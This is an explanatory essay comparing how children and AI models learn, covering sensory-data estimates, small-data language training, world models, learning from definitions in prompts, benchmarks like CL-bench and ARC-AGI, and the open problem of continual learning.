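Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. The LessWrong essay repeats the calculation for a 12-year-old with more cautious inputs. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second for each fibre, an eighth of LeCun's rate. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to the data from the first.

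| To age 12 | LeCun's inputs | The essay's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres that carry separate information | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Bits per second for each fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Waking seconds | 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Visual data | 2.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits | 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits |
| Text for a language model | 10 trillion tokens at 16 bits each | 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each |
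| Text in bits | 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Visual data ÷ text | about 170 | 15 |

On either calculation, the child has received more data than the model. Patel reaches the opposite result by counting tokens. He thinks a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood through all the senses, at least a hundred times fewer than most training corpora contain. Both counts can be right only if a sensory token carries thousands of bits or more, compared with about four bits for a text token. Nobody knows how many of those bits a child learns from, since each second of vision mostly repeats the last.

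Blind people provide a better test than either calculation. In a reply to the essay, Byrnes argued that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, yet people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly needed. If the amount of sensory data explained fast human learning, losing 99% of it should be a severe handicap. The essay's author guesses instead that the other senses together might carry as much data as vision. In that case a blind child would still receive half the data, and Byrnes's argument would be much weaker, though it would hold up better for people who are both deaf and blind. Touch and movement can teach the same facts about solid objects that sight does, so a smaller amount of data may contain most of what is useful, which would make the number of bits a poor measure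 of experience.

Byrnes also objects that models see pictures too. A comparison that includes a child's vision should include the images in a model's training data.

Evolution is the other candidate for hidden pretraining, but the genome limits how much it could have supplied. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds 2 bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, which is too high, and says 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times the size of the genome. Evolution cannot have passed on anything like a trained model's weights. It could have passed on a network design, an update rule and a set of training goals, and Patel thinks it did.

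Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks innate goals matter most. People are born with drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which may direct a child's learning toward useful things. Artificial drives have helped machines too. Agent57, a DeepMind program with built-in rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a well-known Atari set, including games in which ordinary reinforcement learning had scored almost nothing. Byrnes doubts that drives are a large factor and points instead to a method of planning and learning that nobody has discovered yet. On either account, evolution mostly supplied ways of learning, though the genome may also supply some knowledge directly. For instance, infants expect objects to hold together as they move by the age of two months.

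### Giving both learners the same start

Brains are also very large. The LessWrong essay compares their roughly 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Size can explain only a little of the gap in language, since even an infinitely large network would still need about a seventh as much text. Size may matter more for driving. The network that steers a Tesla has to fit in the car's computer, whose 16 gigabytes of memory hold at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. A network this small could plausibly need far more miles to reach the same skill, but nobody has shown that a larger network in the car would learn from fewer miles.

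Byrnes proposed a comparison that removes most of these excuses. A general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

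The essay's author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is a few hundred times a learner's 50 hours. The author also agreed that a few ideas are missing, especially for learning from live experience in a way that carries over to new places. Both sides therefore accept that today's technique does not learn like a person even with a fair start, which supports reading B. They disagree about whether the missing ideas are exotic and how much compute they will need.

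Patel also argues that language models need far more training than people to learn a new skill, even after pretraining. If trillions of tokens only let a model catch up with evolution and childhood, it should then learn new skills as easily as an educated adult does. But companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write worked examples and marking guides, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A trained programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, where a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

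According to the essay, though, pretrained models do learn quickly in some settings. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, and it can use unfamiliar software after reading the documentation once. This quick learning and the need for large amounts of data both seem real, because they involve different kinds of learning. The quick kind is in-context learning, while developers need the large amounts of data when they want a skill to last. Some of that data probably also makes models more reliable at tasks they can already partly do, so the size of the expert industry is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for models to learn something new.

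Machines' need for more practice may not matter commercially. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so a skill can still be worth training even if it takes a thousand times more practice than a person needs. Patel and the essay's author agree on this. Human-level performance without human-level learning is therefore economically attractive, at least for work that changes slowly enough for training to keep up.

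### Language on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge tests language models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words and compete on grammar, comprehension and resemblance to human readers. The third round, the latest with published findings, drew 32 models (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell et al., 2026) announces a fourth round, which keeps the same word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

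A standard grammar test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports a best score of 81% after 10 million words of training and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the combined judgement of a group of adults scores about 96%. Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the small models come close to a model with 70 billion parameters on this test. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), reviewing the first round, concluded that models can learn robust grammatical patterns from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in ways that resemble a child's learning. These results are evidence that basic grammar does not require all of the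 trillions of tokens used in ordinary pretraining.

The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. On forming questions, a standard model scored barely above chance whether it had 10 million or 50 million words, while children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after some 50 million words. The source of the text made no consistent difference. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did about as well as models trained on Wikipedia, and Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that children and these models learn in different ways. The contest also favours the machines, since the rules let a model read its text up to ten times, while a child hears most sentences once.

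Standard training can produce a model that learns new tasks quickly, but only after training on more text than any person ever encounters. In the third round, the organisers tried to replace some of their tests with ones in which a model picks up the task from its prompt, but gave up because models with so little training could not do it reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal machinery for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for a person's whole upbringing.

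The contest's organisers found no strong link between the compute a team used and its score in the two main text tracks, and nobody beat the previous year's winning design in the 100-million-word track. The best new entries changed the network design or the training goal. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) looked for a better way to use compute when training text is limited. They trained ordinary transformers of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words and found, as Kim's team had, that networks past a certain size often did worse on new material. They then built a network that runs the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation but almost no parameters. The extra computation helped slightly. On about 10 million words, the network's average score on three tests peaked at 46.2 with 16 repetitions,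 against 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer.

### Spending compute to save experience

The trade of computing for experience is much larger in games. Some programs learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. They can then practise a situation many times inside the model without returning to the real game.

In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) let a program with a learned world model make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, which is about two hours of play per game. Before each move, the program tries out several actions in its world model, using 16 imagined steps, and picks the one that looks best. It also uses its improved model to revisit earlier moments and work out what it should have done. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average score across the games was 2.43 and its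 median was 1.29.

The program's results varied widely around the average. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, often by a large margin in fast games that reward the player constantly. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 against the human's 70,000, and in Freeway it scored 0. Knowing what doors, clues and roads are for helps most in these games.

Reducing the amount of real play requires more computation. Under Wang and colleagues' settings, the program updates itself about once per real step, and each update reviews 256 past moments and runs 16 imagined steps for each. Over 100,000 real steps, that comes to roughly 400 million imagined steps, or about 4,000 for each real one. In separate tests on simulated robots, more imagined steps improved performance on hard tasks, and the new search method did better with 8 of them than an older one did with 50.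 More computation reduced the real experience needed, and a better method reduced it further for the same amount of computation.

Minecraft shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Finding a diamond takes a long chain of steps, such as making better tools and digging deep. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), a program called DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch within 100 million steps, about eight weeks of continuous play at the game's usual speed. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, although that leaves out the time they spent learning the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), Dreamer 4 learned without playing the live game. It built a simulator with 2 billion parameters from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, using 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips, and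 practised inside that. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI program that had used a hundred times as much data. The simulator learned nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of which keys the player pressed.

Similar trades work on text. The LessWrong essay describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns, in which coloured grids change according to hidden rules. The model then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues taught a model to write new documents related to those in its training text. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having twenty times as much real text.

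Byrnes accepts these results but thinks they are weak evidence about people. He points to AlphaZero, which mastered chess and similar games by playing some 40 million games against itself. Later work showed that such a program needs only a few real games if it can play the rest in its own model. Byrnes thinks the total still matters, because no human master has played 40 million games, real or imagined. For a person, replaying a game mentally also takes time and attention away from new experience. He is right that such programs do not show a machine learning as a person does. For hardware forecasts, though, it matters more that a developer who is short of real experience can make up for it with compute, provided somebody has worked out how.

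Accurate simulators are hard to build outside games. Atari games and Minecraft have clear rewards and fixed rules that a network can learn to predict. Nobody has built a comparable simulator for an office, a hospital or a conversation, and any errors in a simulator carry over into the skill learned there. Oliver Cameron, the head of Odyssey, which builds general world models, told Transformer that today's models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to the small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Improving them takes large amounts of first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Some startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

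## Learning a new concept by being told

People can skip much of the practice that machines need because other people tell them things, as the adult told the child about the zebra. Language models can now take in a definition too, so comparing them with people depends on how well each uses an explanation and how long each retains the knowledge.

### How children learn a word

In 1978 the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett described a nursery school experiment in which they used the word "chromium" for olive green, a colour the children had no settled name for. A teacher asked each child to fetch the chromium tray and not the other one, whose colour she named with a familiar word. The three- and four-year-olds could work out which tray she meant. In a test about a week later, many still remembered part of the meaning from that one request, for example that "chromium" was a colour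 word. Psychologists call this quick first guess *fast mapping*. The children took much longer to learn the exact colour.

Children remember other things they hear in the same way. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom showed unfamiliar objects to young children and adults, called one object a "koba", and mentioned that another was a gift from an uncle. A month later, both groups remembered the fact about the uncle roughly as well as the word. But in 2008 Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found that two-year-olds who had picked the right object for a new word mostly could not find it again five minutes later, unless the experimenter had held it up and named it.

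Explanations do not always beat examples. *Show or Tell?* (2023), by Theodore Sumers, Mark Ho, Robert Hawkins and Thomas Griffiths, compared the two in live experiments where some people taught concepts to others. Some teachers could only show objects that did or did not fit the concept, while others could describe it. In the first experiment, with 416 participants, language worked better when the concepts were complex. In the second, with 568, the researchers removed features such as shape and colour from the teachers' screens. Teaching in words became much worse, but teaching by example did not. Language had worked well because teachers could state the rule in terms of features that both sides knew, which fits the earlier arithmetic on how few labels a phrase like "large and red" replaces. Language helps much less when nobody can state the rule, as in driving, where a learner still needs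 the fifty hours.

### Explanatory models and pattern recognition

The best-known account of the human advantage is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They argue that people learn by building models of the world, small theories of how things work, which they use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They see pattern recognition as only one ingredient. This account would explain why one sentence can teach so much. A person who hears that a friend's car has its brake on the left can change that one part of their theory of how cars work and keep the rest, while a program that has only learned to match situations to actions has no separate part to change.

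"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" takes its main example from Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's first Atari program played for about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two. A person can also switch goals on request, for instance to get the lowest possible score or to beat a friend by as little as possible, while the program would have needed new training for each goal.

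The criticism was fair for the networks of the time, but Lake has since helped to weaken it. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni gave people 14 worked examples of instructions in invented words, one of which meant "do it three times", and asked them to carry out new combinations. People got about 80% right. A standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters did about as well, after training on a long stream of similar puzzles in which the words kept changing their meanings. Memorising meanings did not help, so the network had to learn to work them out from examples. It could not do much outside that kind of puzzle. Still, changing the training tasks had produced an ability that Lake's earlier account treated as weak in neural networks, with very little hardware.

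Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, makes a different objection. In her essay *Stone Soup AI*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), she argues that language models are "cultural technologies" like writing, libraries and internet search, which give people access to what other people have created. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) makes the argument through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the soup folktale, travellers claim to make soup from stones while villagers supply the vegetables and chicken. The stones stand for the algorithms, and the villagers for the people who write the text, label the data and correct the answers.

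In a 2026 talk, Gopnik divided human intelligence into imitation (learning what others already know) and innovation (finding out something new), according to an account published by the John Templeton Foundation. She said four-year-olds are extremely good at thinking of something new: "Grownups, not so good. Large models, terrible." She would reconsider if a system could explore the outside world by itself and change its beliefs as a result. The reporter, Alene Dawson, adds that the difference is "not simply computational power".

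Gopnik's argument is about where experience comes from, which is part of the learning technique, so it supports reading B. It is weaker as a general claim about innovation. In 2023 Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and AI models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a stove and a teapot. People chose the teapot, which has a round base, more often than the models did, but those models are now old. Epoch AI's count of preprints indicates that AI has since contributed to new mathematical research, but mathematics doesn't require exploring the physical world, so this doesn't meet her condition for changing her mind. Her objection also has little to do with learning from explanations, which her distinction counts as imitation.

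### What happens when a prompt defines a word

Suppose someone types into a language model, "A florp is a teapot with no spout. Is a florp good for pouring?" The word "florp" did not appear in the model's training data, and the model's parameters do not change while it processes the question.

The software first splits the text into tokens. An invented word usually becomes two or three familiar fragments, such as "fl" and "orp". Each token then gets a list of numbers that the model learned for it in training. These numbers do not yet link the fragments to teapots.

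The model then passes these lists through its layers, and the step that matters most is *attention*, in which each token collects information from earlier ones. The model multiplies a token's list by three fixed tables of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it passes on. To update the second "florp", the model compares its query *q* with the key *k* of each earlier token and computes a score

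s = q · k / √d

where *d* is the length of the query. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1. If one earlier token scores 6 and 99 others score 0, that token gets 403 / 502, or about 80% of the weight. The model then adds up the values in those proportions.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified a pair of attention steps that helps a model process repeated words. The first step marks each token with what came just before it. The second, which they called an *induction head*, looks up what followed a word the last time it appeared. When "florp" appears a second time, the model can therefore find "is a teapot with no spout" and add some of that content to its representation of the word. Later layers combine this with what the parameters already store about teapots, such as what a spout is for, and the model can answer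 that a florp pours badly. Like the child with the zebra, the model depends on already having the concepts used in the description.

When the conversation ends, the software discards these temporary lists, and "florp" means nothing in the next one.

In 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could use a new word after being told its meaning. Given a one-line definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, the model wrote a sensible sentence with it. Nobody had designed a component for definitions, and the skill came from training on next-token prediction at a very large scale. This is the best evidence against reading B in the area of learning from communication. A developer who had only added compute and text to an earlier language model would have ended up with one that could, for the length of a conversation, learn a word by being told.

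### A language from one grammar book

A harder test uses a whole language. Kalamang is spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea and is almost absent from the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar book of more than 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters matched a reference translation. Tanzer learned from the same materials to provide the human comparison.

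| Direction | Best model, 2023 | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In 2023, models could read only part of the book at a time. The next year, Google put the whole book into Gemini 1.5 Pro's input and reported translations about as good as the human learner's. The model appeared to have learned a language from a description of it.

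In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues split the book into its translated example sentences and its explanations of grammar and tested each part separately. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation program trained on the examples did about as well as a language model with the book. The explanations were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical, especially when the researchers condensed them into a short list of the language's features.

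So the model had been told the grammar but learned mainly from the examples. This fits the view that machines are better at patterns than at explanations, but nobody measured how much Tanzer, who had some training in linguistics and used the same book, would have learned from the examples alone. Translation scores based on matching letters also reward knowing the right words more than getting the grammar right.

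### Tests with invented knowledge

The largest recent test, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses material that experts made up or altered instead of a real language. It gives models 500 documents, such as the laws of a fictional country, a programming language with new syntax, or an unfamiliar product manual. A document and its questions together average about 10,000 tokens. Experts wrote about 17 yes-or-no criteria for each of the 1,899 tasks, and a model solves a task only if another model judges that it meets every criterion. Without the documents, a model solves fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it can't rely on what it memorised in pretraining.

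The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, which spends more compute on each answer, added only 2.5 percentage points. Results got worse as the documents got longer. Like the students in *Show or Tell?*, the models did better when they were told the rules than when they had to work out a law from experimental data or a simulation, where they averaged 11.8%.

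The all-or-nothing scoring makes the models look worse than they are. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved under 23% of the tasks. If failures were scattered at random, a model that met 96% of the criteria would still solve only about half the tasks. The comparison also covers ten models and no people, so the scores don't measure how far the models are from human-level learning.

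As an example of what models miss, Zhong and colleagues describe a 40,000-token manual for a logging system, followed by a short request to record any anomalies. The manual requires the log to include an exact warning phrase if an event number is missing. A model notices the gap in the numbers but leaves out the phrase. About three quarters of the rules about how an answer must behave could not be guessed from the request, but 95.5% could be traced to the document. The best of twelve methods for searching documents or checking answers raised GPT-5.1's score by less than one point.

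Zhong and colleagues got better results with a simple change. They had the model first list every obligation it could find in the document, then answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%. When they used the same amount of compute for general self-criticism instead, the score fell back to its starting level. The model could find the obligations when it had to look for them, but it did not reliably do so by itself.

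*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with everyday material. One user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models replied in chess notation. A nursery child who had just learned "chromium" would have used the remark, since people normally assume that what a speaker has said still applies.

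| Test | When | Models | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | February 2026 | average of ten | 17.2% |
| CL-bench | February 2026 | GPT-5.1, the best of the ten | 23.7% |
| CL-bench | July 2026 | GPT-5.1, listing the rules first | 28.1% |
| CL-bench | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 27.0% |
| CL-bench | September 2026 | Hy4-preview | 27.6% |
| CL-bench Life (chats, logs, personal records) | September 2026 | Hy4-preview | 21.5% |
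| CL-bench Life | October 2026 | average of GPT-6-Luna, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 | 14.6% |
| CL-bench Life | October 2026 | the same four, asking themselves questions first | 21.0% |

Progress is slow compared with other benchmarks in the same year. Neither of the autumn studies tested the newest models from Anthropic or Google, though, so the true best score may be higher. *CLBench-V* (2026), by another team, extends the approach to charts, maps and photographs. Its three levels separately test finding a fact in the supplied material, applying it, and learning new knowledge.

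The September scores come from AllSpark Team (2026), *Learning to Learn from Context*, which also has the cleanest comparison of size with technique. The team changed the names, numbers and order of sections in 3,515 public documents so that a model could not answer from memory. One model had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored nearly zero once the standard was altered. The team kept only questions that a larger model could answer with the document but not without it, and trained a smaller model on about 10,000 of the answers. The smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench, and to 24.6% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 23.9%.

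Changing the training examples therefore helped about as much as making the model 69 times larger. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of technique, because the small model learned from answers written by Qwen3.8 and so still depended on expensive pretraining, and because the team chose its documents to match the categories of the test. But researchers also got a network to learn quickly in Lake and Baroni's puzzles by training it to do so.

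### Why storing what was told is harder

*Fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a finished model on new material, can make such knowledge last by storing it in the parameters, but it works badly for single statements.

One of the reasons is the *reversal curse*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could name the work when asked about Hawthorne, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. When the same fact was in the prompt, the models could answer in either direction.

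The training goal explains the difference. The model learns only to predict the next token, so training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes the title more likely after the name, but not the name more likely after the title. When the sentence is in the model's context, attention can use all of it, so the order doesn't cause this problem. People have a mild version of the problem. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

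Changes in technique can overcome the reversal curse. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta showed that training on text in both normal and reversed order largely removes it. In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues trained a language model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line of a poem, the model produced the preceding line nearly as well as the next one, and it beat the much stronger GPT-4o at producing the preceding line. No one has reported that scale alone removes the curse, although a larger body of text will more often state a fact in both directions.

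In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University gave a model the same facts about invented things either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The test questions required a reversal or a simple deduction, such as concluding from two separate statements that glons are relatives of yomps. The model generalised more flexibly when the facts were in its prompt, though after fine-tuning it could still handle some reversals if the facts belonged to a larger connected structure. Lampinen's team then had the model reason about the facts in its prompt and added its conclusions to the fine-tuning material, which closed much of the gap between the two methods.

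The finding suggests that a fact's consequences have to be worked out before the fact is stored in the parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found something similar in 2023 with made-up biographies. A network trained on one version of each biography could recite the text but rarely answer questions about it, while a network trained on several versions could answer them. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that during fine-tuning, models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and became more likely to make up answers to other questions as they eventually learned the unfamiliar facts.

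### Forgetting

New learning also damages old learning. Networks store each fact across many parameters, and each parameter helps store many facts. Suppose a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and outputs a·x + b·y. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it must learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only *a* affects that answer, so training raises *a* to 3. As a result, the input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

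Setting a = 3 and b = −1 fits both facts. Training on the new fact alone cannot find these values, because the error on the new fact does not depend on the old one. Alternating between the two facts would find them. Developers do the same on a large scale when they mix old material into new training.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a network that had learned to add ones but lost the skill while learning to add twos. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It persists in modern models, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, some evidence suggests that larger language models may be more prone to it. The brain seems to get around it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns of cells that overlap little, while the neocortex, which more closely resembles an artificial network, changes slowly.

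A network can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on a new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. Some units had stopped responding to anything, and others had become copies of one another. The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to random values. A network trained this way kept learning.

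Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. The interview summary in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiment with pictures only weakly supports that claim, because it tested whether a network could learn the next pair, not whether it remembered the earlier ones. A related method by Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood (2024) addresses both forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn by protecting useful parameters and disturbing the others, but only on networks far smaller than a commercial language model.

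### Writing documents into weights or notes

Developers can add something new to a model without changing every parameter. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small addition. If a layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, about 17 million, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Only about 131,000 numbers need training, or 0.8% of the original. Transformer compares the addition to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

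Other methods prepare the material more carefully. Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues at Stanford (2024) started with 1.3 million tokens of books and articles. They had GPT-4 write 600 million tokens on the connections between the people, places and ideas in them, about 460 times as much text as the originals. A model trained on that text could answer questions without the originals, and got about four fifths of the benefit of having them available. This is a direct way to turn compute into lasting knowledge, but it uses a lot of compute, whereas a person can remember who the villain of a novel was after reading it once.

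Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT went further in 2025 with SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study material. The model reads a passage, writes implications and restatements of it, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers after training.

| Training on one passage, then answering without it | Correct answers |
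|---|---|
| No training | 32.7% |
| The passage as written | 33.5% |
| The passage plus the model's notes, before it learned to write them well | 39.7% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training the model on the passage alone had almost no effect. Training it on the notes worked, but as it was trained on one passage after another, it got worse at the earlier ones.

Google researchers have tried changing the network itself. Their Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has layers that change at different speeds, so that fast ones can absorb new information while slow ones retain old information. Google's test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion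 parameters, and the tests measured forgetting more than learning new skills in realistic settings.

The alternative is to leave the parameters unchanged and write notes. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the harness has usually put a stored file into the prompt. Qi and colleagues describe some research systems that collect strategies from earlier tasks in the same way, and others that practise on a document and save the result as a written skill. Practising takes a lot of compute when the document serves only one request. One such system used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task on CL-bench Life, more than twenty times as many as Qi and colleagues' own method, and solved fewer tasks.

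Notes and long inputs can hold a lot of information. The largest inputs hold about 2 million tokens, which is roughly two months of everything a person hears and reads, by Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens for a whole upbringing. Beyond that, the software has to choose which notes to load, and it can choose wrongly. The notes also pass through the same reading process that missed the warning phrase and the chess player's remark.

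### Is continual learning close?

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

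Transformer also quotes people who think the question matters less than it appears to. The researcher Nathan Lambert called continual learning a distraction for clever people and argued that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from the human version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that models would transform the world even if they never acquired continual learning. Lambert's position directly contradicts reading B. It has some support, since in-context learning did appear through scaling, and larger inputs and better notes have proved enough for tasks that seemed to need lasting memory. But forgetting and one-directional storage follow from the update rule, and the improvements so far have come from people changing the training material, the goal or the network.

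Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the results without overwriting what it knew. He thought Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less" and did not regard it as a breakthrough. Ali Behrouz, its lead author, doubted that it would be enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guessed that the field needed three to five more big papers.

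By early December 2026, Douglas's prediction had less than a month left, and nobody had publicly fulfilled it by Liu's standard. The leading models that Qi and colleagues tested in the autumn were still frozen networks that reread the whole conversation at every call. So far the timing favors Patel's side. But the delay is weaker evidence that the problem is difficult than it looks, because large companies keep much of their research private and have reasons to freeze the parameters even if they could do otherwise. A model that learned from every chat would also learn from hostile users. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept changing afterward.

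## Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Most tests can't show how well a frozen model learns within a session, because a good score may come from knowledge it picked up in pretraining. Several groups have therefore built tests from invented puzzles, obscure games and day-long jobs, and measured how quickly machines master them. In the first half of 2026, most results supported the view that machines do not learn as people do, but by December most counted against it, at least for learning within one session.

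### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet published the first of these tests, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his 2019 definition of intelligence. Each task has its own hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The test-taker sees a few worked pairs, such as grids in which every closed green outline gains a yellow filling, and must produce the right output for a new grid. The rules require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as noticing objects and counting them. ARC-AGI-2, published in 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, found that people solved roughly 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on average. In both tests the test-taker receives all the evidence at the start, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls what they measure passive.

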